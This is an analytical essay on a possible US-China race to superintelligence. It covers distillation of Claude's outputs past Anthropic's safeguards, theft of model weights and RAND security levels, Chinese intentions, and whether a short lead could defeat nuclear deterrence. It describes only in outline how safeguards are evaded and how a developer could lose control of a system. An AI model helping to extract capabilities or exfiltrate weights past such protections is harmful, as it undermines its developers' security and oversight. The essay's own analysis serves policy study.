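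Kimi K3's poor results at hacking may show a limit of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests about advanced hacking, so Moonshot had few such answers to train on. But Anthropic says that Z.ai extracted hacking skills from American models for GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If so, the safeguards did not block everything, and Moonshot may simply have cared less about hacking.

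A distilled model can surpass its teacher if it also learns from other sources. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to play Go by imitating human games, then became stronger than any human by playing against itself. A company could likewise train a model on Claude's answers, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions software can check. It could also combine the best skills of several teachers. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on some benchmarks, and Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi K3's success came from Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources.

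Timing also limits distillation, because a rival can't query a model it has no access to. Rivals had to wait more than three months for a public model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview.

American companies are getting better at stopping distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Even a 99 per cent cut would leave 160,000 of 16 million exchanges, slightly more than DeepSeek's entire campaign, and distillers would presumably keep the most useful questions.

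### People and methods

Researchers know things that aren't in any paper, such as which ideas failed and what to do when a training run goes wrong. They can take this knowledge to a new employer or reveal it in conversation. Some also take documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

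A stolen training method helps a rival more slowly than a stolen model, because the rival still has to train a model with it, but it helps with every later model too. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, methods that are six months newer cut it by about 42 per cent. That would help a country with a seventh of America's computing power, but it would not make up for the chips the country lacks. A secret method that superintelligence depended on would be worth far more, and a description of it might fit on a few pages.

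### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets almost all of its abilities, including those its owner blocks or has never noticed. The thief can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run the model at scale. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and copies were on the open internet within about a week.

The usual way of describing protection against this comes from a RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It defines five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

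| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand an operation with about a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. RAND judged that no company could reach this level at the time and that doing so would probably require government help. A state that thought a rival was about to build superintelligence would surely make stealing it a top priority, so SL5 is the relevant standard.

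The companies claim much weaker security than that. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, or sophisticated insiders, which makes it roughly SL3 at best. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended that the industry reach about SL4 for AI that could fully automate AI research, but did not claim that Google had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic, citing RAND's judgement, gave SL5 as an example of a safeguard that one company might be unable to provide alone.

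The American accusations of 2026 were about model outputs, which suggests that Chinese companies did not have the weights. If they had, they would have had little reason to send Claude millions of questions. But an intelligence agency that had stolen a model might not share it with those companies.

### What Soviet spies saved

The best-known theft of a strategic technology is Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of that design.

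The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building the bomb. The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years. By that estimate, it would have lasted five or six without the spies, so espionage shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Espionage couldn't save more time because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Holloway thinks the shortage of uranium was the main constraint on the project's pace.

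AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) suggests that secrecy about a superintelligence project may be futile, citing the Manhattan Project's leaks. The comparison may understate the danger, because a rival that stole a model's weights would have the finished product, not just instructions like those the spies took for making a bomb. China already has data centres to run it, though far fewer than America.

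### Do secrets go stale?

Stealing one of today's models probably wouldn't help a rival for long, because AI moves quickly and the model would soon be out of date. If China is about half a year behind, a model stolen now would be better than its own for roughly that long. Suppose the theft cut China's lag to one month, and its own researchers then progressed at 80 per cent of the American pace. After a year the lag would have grown to about three and a half months. But a superintelligence stolen soon after training wouldn't need to stay useful for long, because the thief could immediately have it improve itself or build something else.

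Copying files doesn't transfer know-how, and engineers often struggle to make someone else's method work. This is much less of a problem with weights than with methods, and Chinese companies already know how to train and run models with trillions of weights. Know-how isn't always enough, either. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, but Britain didn't test one until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, because it had started its own programme later and with fewer resources.

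Even perfect copying can't put a rival ahead by itself. If China stole every new American model within two weeks, it would always be two weeks behind. But after a theft, a small improvement of its own or a short American delay would be enough to put it ahead. A two-week pause would use up all of a two-week lead, but only a small part of an eight-month one.

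## Whether a rival is trying, and how close it is

If the present gap holds, China will be able to build a superintelligence about half a year after the United States. People who assess threats consider a rival's ability, its intentions, and whether anyone would notice in time to respond. China's ability is the easiest of these to measure. Its intentions are harder to judge, because some Chinese companies talk about superintelligence while the government talks mostly about putting AI into factories, hospitals and schools.

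### What Chinese companies want

On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual conference in Hangzhou that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was ASI. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) describes his three-phase roadmap, from general intelligence to AI that acts by itself to AI that improves itself. Wu expected superintelligence to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers", according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. The writer Afra Wang, in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), thought it was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence.

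Ten days later Jared Perlo of NBC News reported that superintelligence was becoming a topic of discussion in China and that some Americans had noticed. Wu had talked about it, but Alibaba rents out computing power, so his speech about how much of it the world will need also promoted the company's business.

Alibaba's plans were less dramatic than the speech. The company was spending 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, with more to follow, and it expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26 per cent more each year. If chips became 50 per cent more energy-efficient each year, Alibaba's computing power would grow about 1.9-fold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Alibaba's AI computing could grow faster than this, because the energy figure includes ordinary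 servers. Still, the company doesn't seem to expect to win a race by outspending everyone.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has been talking about AGI for longer. "Our destination is AGI," he told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). In July 2026 a purported transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors spread across the Chinese internet. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates some of his answers. In it, he tells the investors that a new DeepSeek model should first of all be useful to DeepSeek, because a model that helps its researchers build the next one is "the fastest route to AGI". He expects no single critical point, but thinks progress may become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research, which is very close to the idea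 of an intelligence explosion.

The transcript is probably at least roughly accurate, though Liang has not confirmed it. The state-owned outlet Yicai reported the remarks as his, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, and they fit what he said in 2024. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of what he had said. His frustration doesn't show that the transcript is real, because he might have been as angry about a forgery.

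If so, DeepSeek wants AGI but doesn't think it is close to having it. Liang says nobody has found a method that really works for continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after training. AI was already very useful in DeepSeek's own research, but only when it worked alongside people. About half the company's core researchers were labelling data.

Chips are a further constraint. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. If those chips match the average for Huawei's 2026 output, they are equivalent to about 9,400 H100s, or less than 1 per cent of SpaceX's Colossus 2. DeepSeek also has other chips, including some that Liang reportedly called "noncompliant". Liang expected America to keep its advantage in capability for now. Nobody raised the dangers of AGI in four hours of discussion.

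Liang also told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open. If he kept to that, Americans could download a DeepSeek superintelligence on the day he released it. But he might change his mind once he had one, or Beijing could block the release.

### What the Chinese government wants

China's main government policy on AI focuses on adoption. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (August 2025), the State Council called on every ministry and province to speed up the adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society. SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan* gives the targets as more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley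 sold Washington an AI race*.

The Chinese government's behaviour matches its policy. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Industrial robots are useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AGI. The draft included an instruction to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as translated in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that AGI gets less than half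 a sentence in 140 pages.

Even that half-sentence is ambiguous, because the usual Chinese translation of AGI, 通用人工智能, is literally closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official could use it for a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or for a model that works in many industries.

The plan is much clearer about leadership and military power. It promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which includes AI and autonomous weapons. China could pursue both aims without seeking superintelligence.

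Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party is pursuing both AGI and AI adoption, rather than choosing between them, because each helps the other. Adoption brings in money and political support, and breakthroughs give China technology that foreigners cannot cut off. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson also reports that the city of Beijing and two national ministries have backed an AGI institute, known as BIGAI, since 2020, and that Shanghai published an AGI research programme in 2025.

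Johnson shows that parts of the Chinese state pay for AGI research. His claim that AGI is central to national strategy is less convincing. Xi was talking about AI in general. The passages Johnson quotes from the 2025 AI+ policy are about agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and "applied AGI" is his own description of them.

BIGAI is also an unusual rival to OpenAI because its director, Song-Chun Zhu, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will have to interact with the physical world. The institute is little threat to the American lead if he is wrong, but it could be a serious one if he is right, because mastering a method that the leader has not is one of the few ways for a follower to get ahead.

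A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably concentrate the country's chips in one or two projects. Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to do this. Liang complained to his investors that China had far too many companies building basic models and was spreading its resources thin, which supports that finding.

On the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but isn't fixated on AGI. Another guest, former White House official David Edelman, partly disagreed. He thought Americans often used the race to justify policies they already wanted, while in China the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic". But he also thought the Chinese government was pursuing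 applications of AI, so the race he described isn't necessarily a race to superintelligence.

On this evidence, Beijing wants to lead in AI and shows little interest in superintelligence, but allows its companies to pursue it. A Chinese company could build a superintelligence without Beijing asking for it. The American government didn't start its country's pursuit of superintelligence either. Fan and Li list China's national AI investment fund among DeepSeek's backers, so the Chinese state already has a stake in the attempt.

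### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies AI risk, thinks Americans have largely invented the race. His article for The Wire China is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story that China is determined to reach superintelligence and use it to gain lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors".

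One of his co-authors argues in Transformer that the story has been very useful to American companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to Trump's AI action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

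Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. At least one must be wrong about how to win, and each recommended the policy that suited its business.

Companies' warnings that China is racing are poor evidence, because a company that benefits from such warnings would give them whether or not they were true. None of this shows that China isn't racing, however, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who give the same warnings have no obvious commercial interest in doing so. Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique also applies better to claims about Beijing than to claims about Chinese companies, since Wu's speech didn't come from Washington.

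American politicians still describe AI as a contest with China. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). We can learn what Washington fears from such remarks, but nothing new about Beijing.

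### Intentions can change

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China today, China could change course by next year. Beijing defended its zero-Covid policy for nearly three years and then dropped most of it within weeks at the end of 2022. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing now, warn that it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that there is a race.

A change of Chinese policy could have a large effect quickly, because China already has the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the government took control of half of them, it would have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The chips are of many types and in many places, which would make them much less useful for a single training run, and Chinese companies would have to turn customers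 away. But such a reorganisation might take only months, whereas catching up in chip-making machines would take a decade or more. It is therefore safer to base an estimate mainly on what China could do with the chips it has than on its present intentions, which might change.

China might also be hiding its intentions. Rendall and colleagues say only that it doesn't appear to be racing "at any rate in public", and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. A well-hidden programme would look the same from outside. But someone who uses this argument too freely will treat both evidence and its absence as proof of a programme. A big programme would also be hard to hide, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and researchers known to colleagues abroad.

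### Other possible rivals

A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of them can compete at the frontier today, because the United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

Russia has excellent mathematicians and spies, but sanctions restrict its supply of chips, and many of its technology workers left after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its best chance would be to steal the weights of a finished model. It would become a much more serious rival if China also gave it the chips to run it.

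The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and both are building large data centres. They depend on American chips, which Washington can refuse to license for export, and on American companies for much of the expertise. That dependence could lessen if the data centres grew large enough to run a superintelligence at scale, because a Gulf government that obtained the weights could then seize the chips on its territory.

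A company acting alone poses a different problem from a foreign government, because the American companies are closer to superintelligence. But they need enormous data centres, which the government can find and cut off from power. A company could defy the government more easily if superintelligence needs little compute. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current capability in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). By then the leader should be far ahead, so small projects matter mainly if the leaders stop or if superintelligence is already close.

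### Three wrong estimates

Fear of a German atomic bomb was one of the main reasons for the Manhattan Project. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's greatest physicists. But in 1942 the German army gave up control of the project because it didn't expect a weapon in time for the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans hadn't even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had managed two years earlier. The Allies had inferred a large programme from German talent. The lesson for AI is to look at how many chips a laboratory gets as well as who works there.

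American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. CIA analysts thought the Soviets could test an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably would in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. An American plane collected radioactive dust from the explosion on 3 September, but the CIA repeated its old dates in a memorandum of 20 September.

Espionage may explain much of this error. The historian David Holloway estimates that spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years. By that estimate, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without them, after the CIA's earliest date. The CIA did not yet know how much Klaus Fuchs had passed on, and he confessed only in January 1950. Forecasts of Chinese progress should likewise allow for undiscovered thefts.

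The missile gap was a false alarm. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, favoured high estimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

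Khrushchev and the US Air Force both gained from making the Soviet missile force look bigger. American AI companies that want government help and Chinese executives who want investors have a similar shared interest in making Chinese AI look more advanced. A direct count settled the argument about missiles, and the nearest equivalent in AI is worth spending a lot on.

### What the warning signs can reveal

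**Chip purchases.** Customs records, company accounts and court cases give a rough idea of how many chips China has, but the errors are very large. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone would be enough to fill another data center the size of Colossus 2. Chip counts also don't show what the chips are for. A change in Chinese policy may be more informative. If Beijing suddenly let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, that would suggest it now cared more about computing power than about self-reliance.

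**Power use.** A million H100-equivalents would need about 2.1 gigawatts if they used power at the same rate as those in Huawei's Horinger data centre. That is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, but only 0.4 per cent of the generating capacity China added in 2025, so it would be easy to miss in national statistics. Satellite images of a single site are more useful because they can show substations, cooling equipment and waste heat. They can't show whether the chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions, and a developer could spread the work over several sites.

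**Researchers who stop publishing.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, and he was right. Silence is weaker evidence in AI, because companies also keep methods secret to make money. A publication also doesn't show who had an idea first. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) describes efficient methods that Tencent and DeepSeek had published, and mentions the suggestion that Western laboratories may have quietly used them already. Silence from DeepSeek would be stronger evidence than silence from most companies, because Liang has made openness part of his plan.

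**Secrecy.** A government that valued AI researchers as it values weapons scientists would restrict their travel, guard their buildings and perhaps remove their names from public view. There are small signs of this. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. But the authorities could also have wanted to prevent arrests, poaching or leaks of ordinary trade secrets.

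**Models kept for internal use.** Models that a company keeps for itself would be the most important sign during an intelligence explosion, and they are the hardest to see. If DeepSeek's first aim is to build models that help DeepSeek, it could use a strong one for months before anyone outside knew. Test results on published models therefore show only a lower limit on what a company's models can do. An outsider might notice that a company's chips were busy while its sales were flat, or that its new models were improving unusually fast. To learn more, an intelligence agency would probably need a source inside the company or access to its computers.

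These signs differ in how much warning they give. A new data centre takes a year or more to build, so satellites should spot it well before it opens, but a company can switch an existing one from serving customers to training a model in days. Once a rival has built a superintelligence, planes can't confirm it by collecting radioactive dust, as they can after a nuclear test.

### Who is watching

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the broadest public assignment. NIST, the agency that houses it, says CAISI must assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of the international competition. CAISI can test a Chinese model once it has access to it, but is much less able to judge what Beijing intends or what DeepSeek hasn't released.

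Finding out whether a rival is trying to build superintelligence is a job for the intelligence agencies. Under Trump's 2025 action plan, they are to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, sees licence applications and investigates smuggling. Someone then has to combine the test results, the secret intelligence and the chip data.

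Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the natural person to judge the threat. But he also runs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so he helps decide what to do about it. This may speed up decisions, but it may also tempt analysts to find the threat that the policy assumes, which was part of the trouble with the missile gap.

### How to state the estimate

Words alone are a poor way to express a risk like this. In 1951 American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. American intelligence agencies now attach numbers to such words. "Unlikely", for example, means a chance of 20 to 45 per cent, though many readers would think an "unlikely" risk could be ignored.

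A useful estimate says exactly what might happen, gives a range of probabilities and shows where they come from. Take the event that China has a superintelligence before the United States does. Let p be the chance that, before anyone gets there, Beijing concentrates the country's chips and money on superintelligence. Then

P(China first) = p × P(first with a push) + (1 − p) × P(first without one).

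The inputs can only be judgements. Suppose p is between 20 and 60 per cent. Without a push, China's companies might have a 10 to 30 per cent chance of being first, which is somewhat lower than a lead of a few months would imply by itself, because American companies have much more compute in reserve. With a push, the chance might be 20 to 50 per cent. The lowest inputs give an overall chance of 12 per cent, the middle values 26 per cent, and the highest 42 per cent.

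Analysts should also decide in advance which observations would change their minds. They can do this with Bayes' rule, which says that the odds of a push should rise in proportion to how much likelier a sign is if there is a push than if there isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with a push ÷ chance of the sign without one).

The table starts from a 40 per cent chance of a push, which is odds of 2 to 3. The multipliers are illustrative.

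| Sign | Times likelier with a push | New chance of a push |
|---|---|---|
| A leading Chinese company stops publishing | 1.5 | 50% |
| China bans its top AI researchers from travelling | 2 | 57% |
| A 2-gigawatt AI site appears with no evident customers | 5 | 77% |
| Beijing orders companies to pool their chips | 20 | 93% |

Multiplying all four together would be wrong, because a single decision in Beijing could produce several of them at once. By the same rule, each year that China leaves its chips scattered among competing companies should make analysts think a push is somewhat less likely.

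Beijing's intentions matter less to the forecast than the attention they get suggests. An order to pool chips would make a push almost certain, but it raises the middle estimate of China being first only from 26 to 34 per cent, because Chinese companies already have a fair chance without a push. The increase would be larger for someone who thinks a push would help much more. Evidence that China had stolen the weights of America's best model could matter more than any sign in the table, because such a theft could reduce the American lead to weeks, and either country might then be first.

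## What a state could do if it had superintelligence first

A state with the only superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, but a rival with a few nuclear submarines might still be able to refuse its demands. The outcome depends mostly on how fast the state could turn good ideas into working weapons, and on whether it would dare to use them against a nuclear power.

### The argument for world domination

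A state has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage if it is superior enough to dominate the world. How much superiority that takes depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating a rival is also much harder than destroying it. The United States and Russia, for example, can each destroy the other but can't control what it does.

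The argument that superintelligence would bring such an advantage has four premises:

1. Superintelligence gives a state overwhelming military or economic means.
2. The state's lead lasts long enough to use them.
3. The state can direct the system.
4. No rival can deter the state.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and finds versions of it in the writings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, among others. The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion 41 per cent. Theft could end the lead early, and the developers could lose control of the system. Even if neither happened, the state would need weapons or wealth that no rival could deter it from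 using.

### Aschenbrenner's case

The best-known argument that even a short lead would be decisive comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, working on weapons day and night. They might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

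The comparison with Iraq works for a lead of two or three years, which at ten times the normal pace equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. A six-month lead equals only five years. The comparison is also weaker for a rival with nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none.

Aschenbrenner argues that a shorter lead could also be decisive, because in a fast intelligence explosion a few months could separate AI that is about as clever as people from AI that is far cleverer. He thinks a state might win with the first superintelligences before it had deployed them widely, by using them to shut down the enemy's forces through hacking or to threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones.

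Hacking would be the quickest route, because it needs no new factories. A superintelligence might disable an enemy's air defences, supply systems and the networks that carry nuclear launch orders. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that America's nuclear networks include more than 150 systems. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who also took part in the discussion, considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear state's command networks, and also the hardest to assess. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, warns that autonomous weapons could add to the damage by attacking command centres very quickly.

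But cutting off communications with a submarine doesn't necessarily stop it from firing. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the captain to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if its leadership appeared to have been killed.

An attacker would therefore have to find the submarines. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI might locate them by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the wakes of moving submarines, along with lasers that can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow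 each submarine. Winter-Levy objects that such drones have little endurance and that the attacker would need an enormous number of them. The defender could also confuse the drones by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

Missiles on trucks are probably easier to find. Satellites can photograph the roads, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI system would have plenty of pictures to learn from. The defender can cover roads with netting and build dummy trucks.

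Missile defence would only have to stop the missiles that survived the attack. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, which would be a huge change from today. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Aschenbrenner also expects new weapons, such as mosquito-sized drones carrying poison, and very fast economic growth, possibly tens of per cent a year. A state would need a lead of years to win through growth. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, after ten years the first is about ten times as large and can pay for far bigger armed forces. After six months it is only 12 per cent larger, and if the follower then begins to grow just as fast, the gap stays at 12 per cent.

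### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even if one state got superintelligence first. His chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it.

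Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, in which size and strength count for a lot. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by running a greater risk of nuclear war, even if its army is losing. That would still be true if a superintelligence made one side's army ten times better.

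To escape this situation, the leading state would have to destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop everything it fired. A disarming strike involves thousands of steps that must work together the first time, because nobody can rehearse it against a real enemy. A superintelligence could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on assumptions about the enemy's forces that nobody could fully check.

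The defender can also cheaply make the attacker less certain by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air or letting coin tosses decide its movements. Even a superintelligence cannot predict a coin toss made in private. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

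The point about testing is strong, but it applies less to finding weapons than to destroying them. An attacker could secretly track enemy submarines for months and check whether its predictions of their movements were right. It still couldn't test whether it would hit them all before any fired, or know whether it had failed to detect a weapon.

Fearon admits that deterrence would fail if a superintelligence could control the minds of enemy leaders. But he thinks that if we assume AI could have any power the laws of physics permit, we can imagine endless threats and can't protect ourselves against any of them. This is a good reason to leave such powers out of most planning, but it isn't evidence that they are impossible.

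Pimpale replies that the defender's countermeasures may not keep their cost advantage. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is too expensive to sustain. If AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000, the leader can afford to try to intercept every missile.

Decoys could reverse the cost advantage again. Suppose each missile releases 19 decoys that cost $10,000 each. The missile and its decoys cost $1.19 million, but firing an interceptor at each of the 20 objects costs $2 million. The leader would regain the advantage only if its AI could tell the warhead from the decoys, or if interceptors became even cheaper.

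### A six-month lead against submarines

A nuclear state with three missile submarines at sea and 100 missiles on trucks might face a rival that reaches superintelligence six months before it does. On the first day, the rival could begin hacking and start to re-examine all the sonar and satellite data it has ever collected. It wouldn't yet have the satellites, drones and interceptors that its superintelligence might design.

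Strategic weapons take a long time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. Even at ten times the normal speed, building it would take about 13 months. A satellite is quicker to build, but the rival would need a great many of them.

For most of the six months, then, the rival would have to rely on weapons and sensors it already had. If these gave it a 98 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, and the chances were independent, it would have a 94 per cent chance of destroying all three. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so if one escaped, a missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of the warheads could let as many as 20 through. The trucks would be a smaller threat to the rival. If it had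 a 99 per cent chance of destroying each truck, it would miss one on average, and missile defence might intercept its missiles.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a way to judge whether 94 per cent is enough. Leaving out the fixed cost of the attack, a first strike is worth making only if

π > D / (V + D),

where π is the chance of success, V is the value of success and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. If retaliation would be 50 times as bad as success would be good, the strike needs a better than 98 per cent chance of success. The attacker would have to be at least 99.3 per cent sure of destroying each submarine. The same paper assumes that whoever wins a race to AGI will dominate the loser so completely that there is no retaliation to fear, but this is the very point that Fearon disputes.

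If the defender knows what its rival has, it can also use six months to send more submarines to sea, scatter its launchers and put out decoys, without any superintelligence of its own. But it may not know what its rival has. Winter-Levy observes that other countries would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice that it had become much better at analysing the data it already collected. Something similar happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviets were slow to adapt.

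A six-month lead therefore probably wouldn't be enough to disarm this state. The main exception would be if the rival's sensors already picked up traces of every submarine and it lacked only the analysis to find them. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger for a lead of two or three years, which might be enough time to build new satellites and drones, but the defender would also have more time to notice the buildup.

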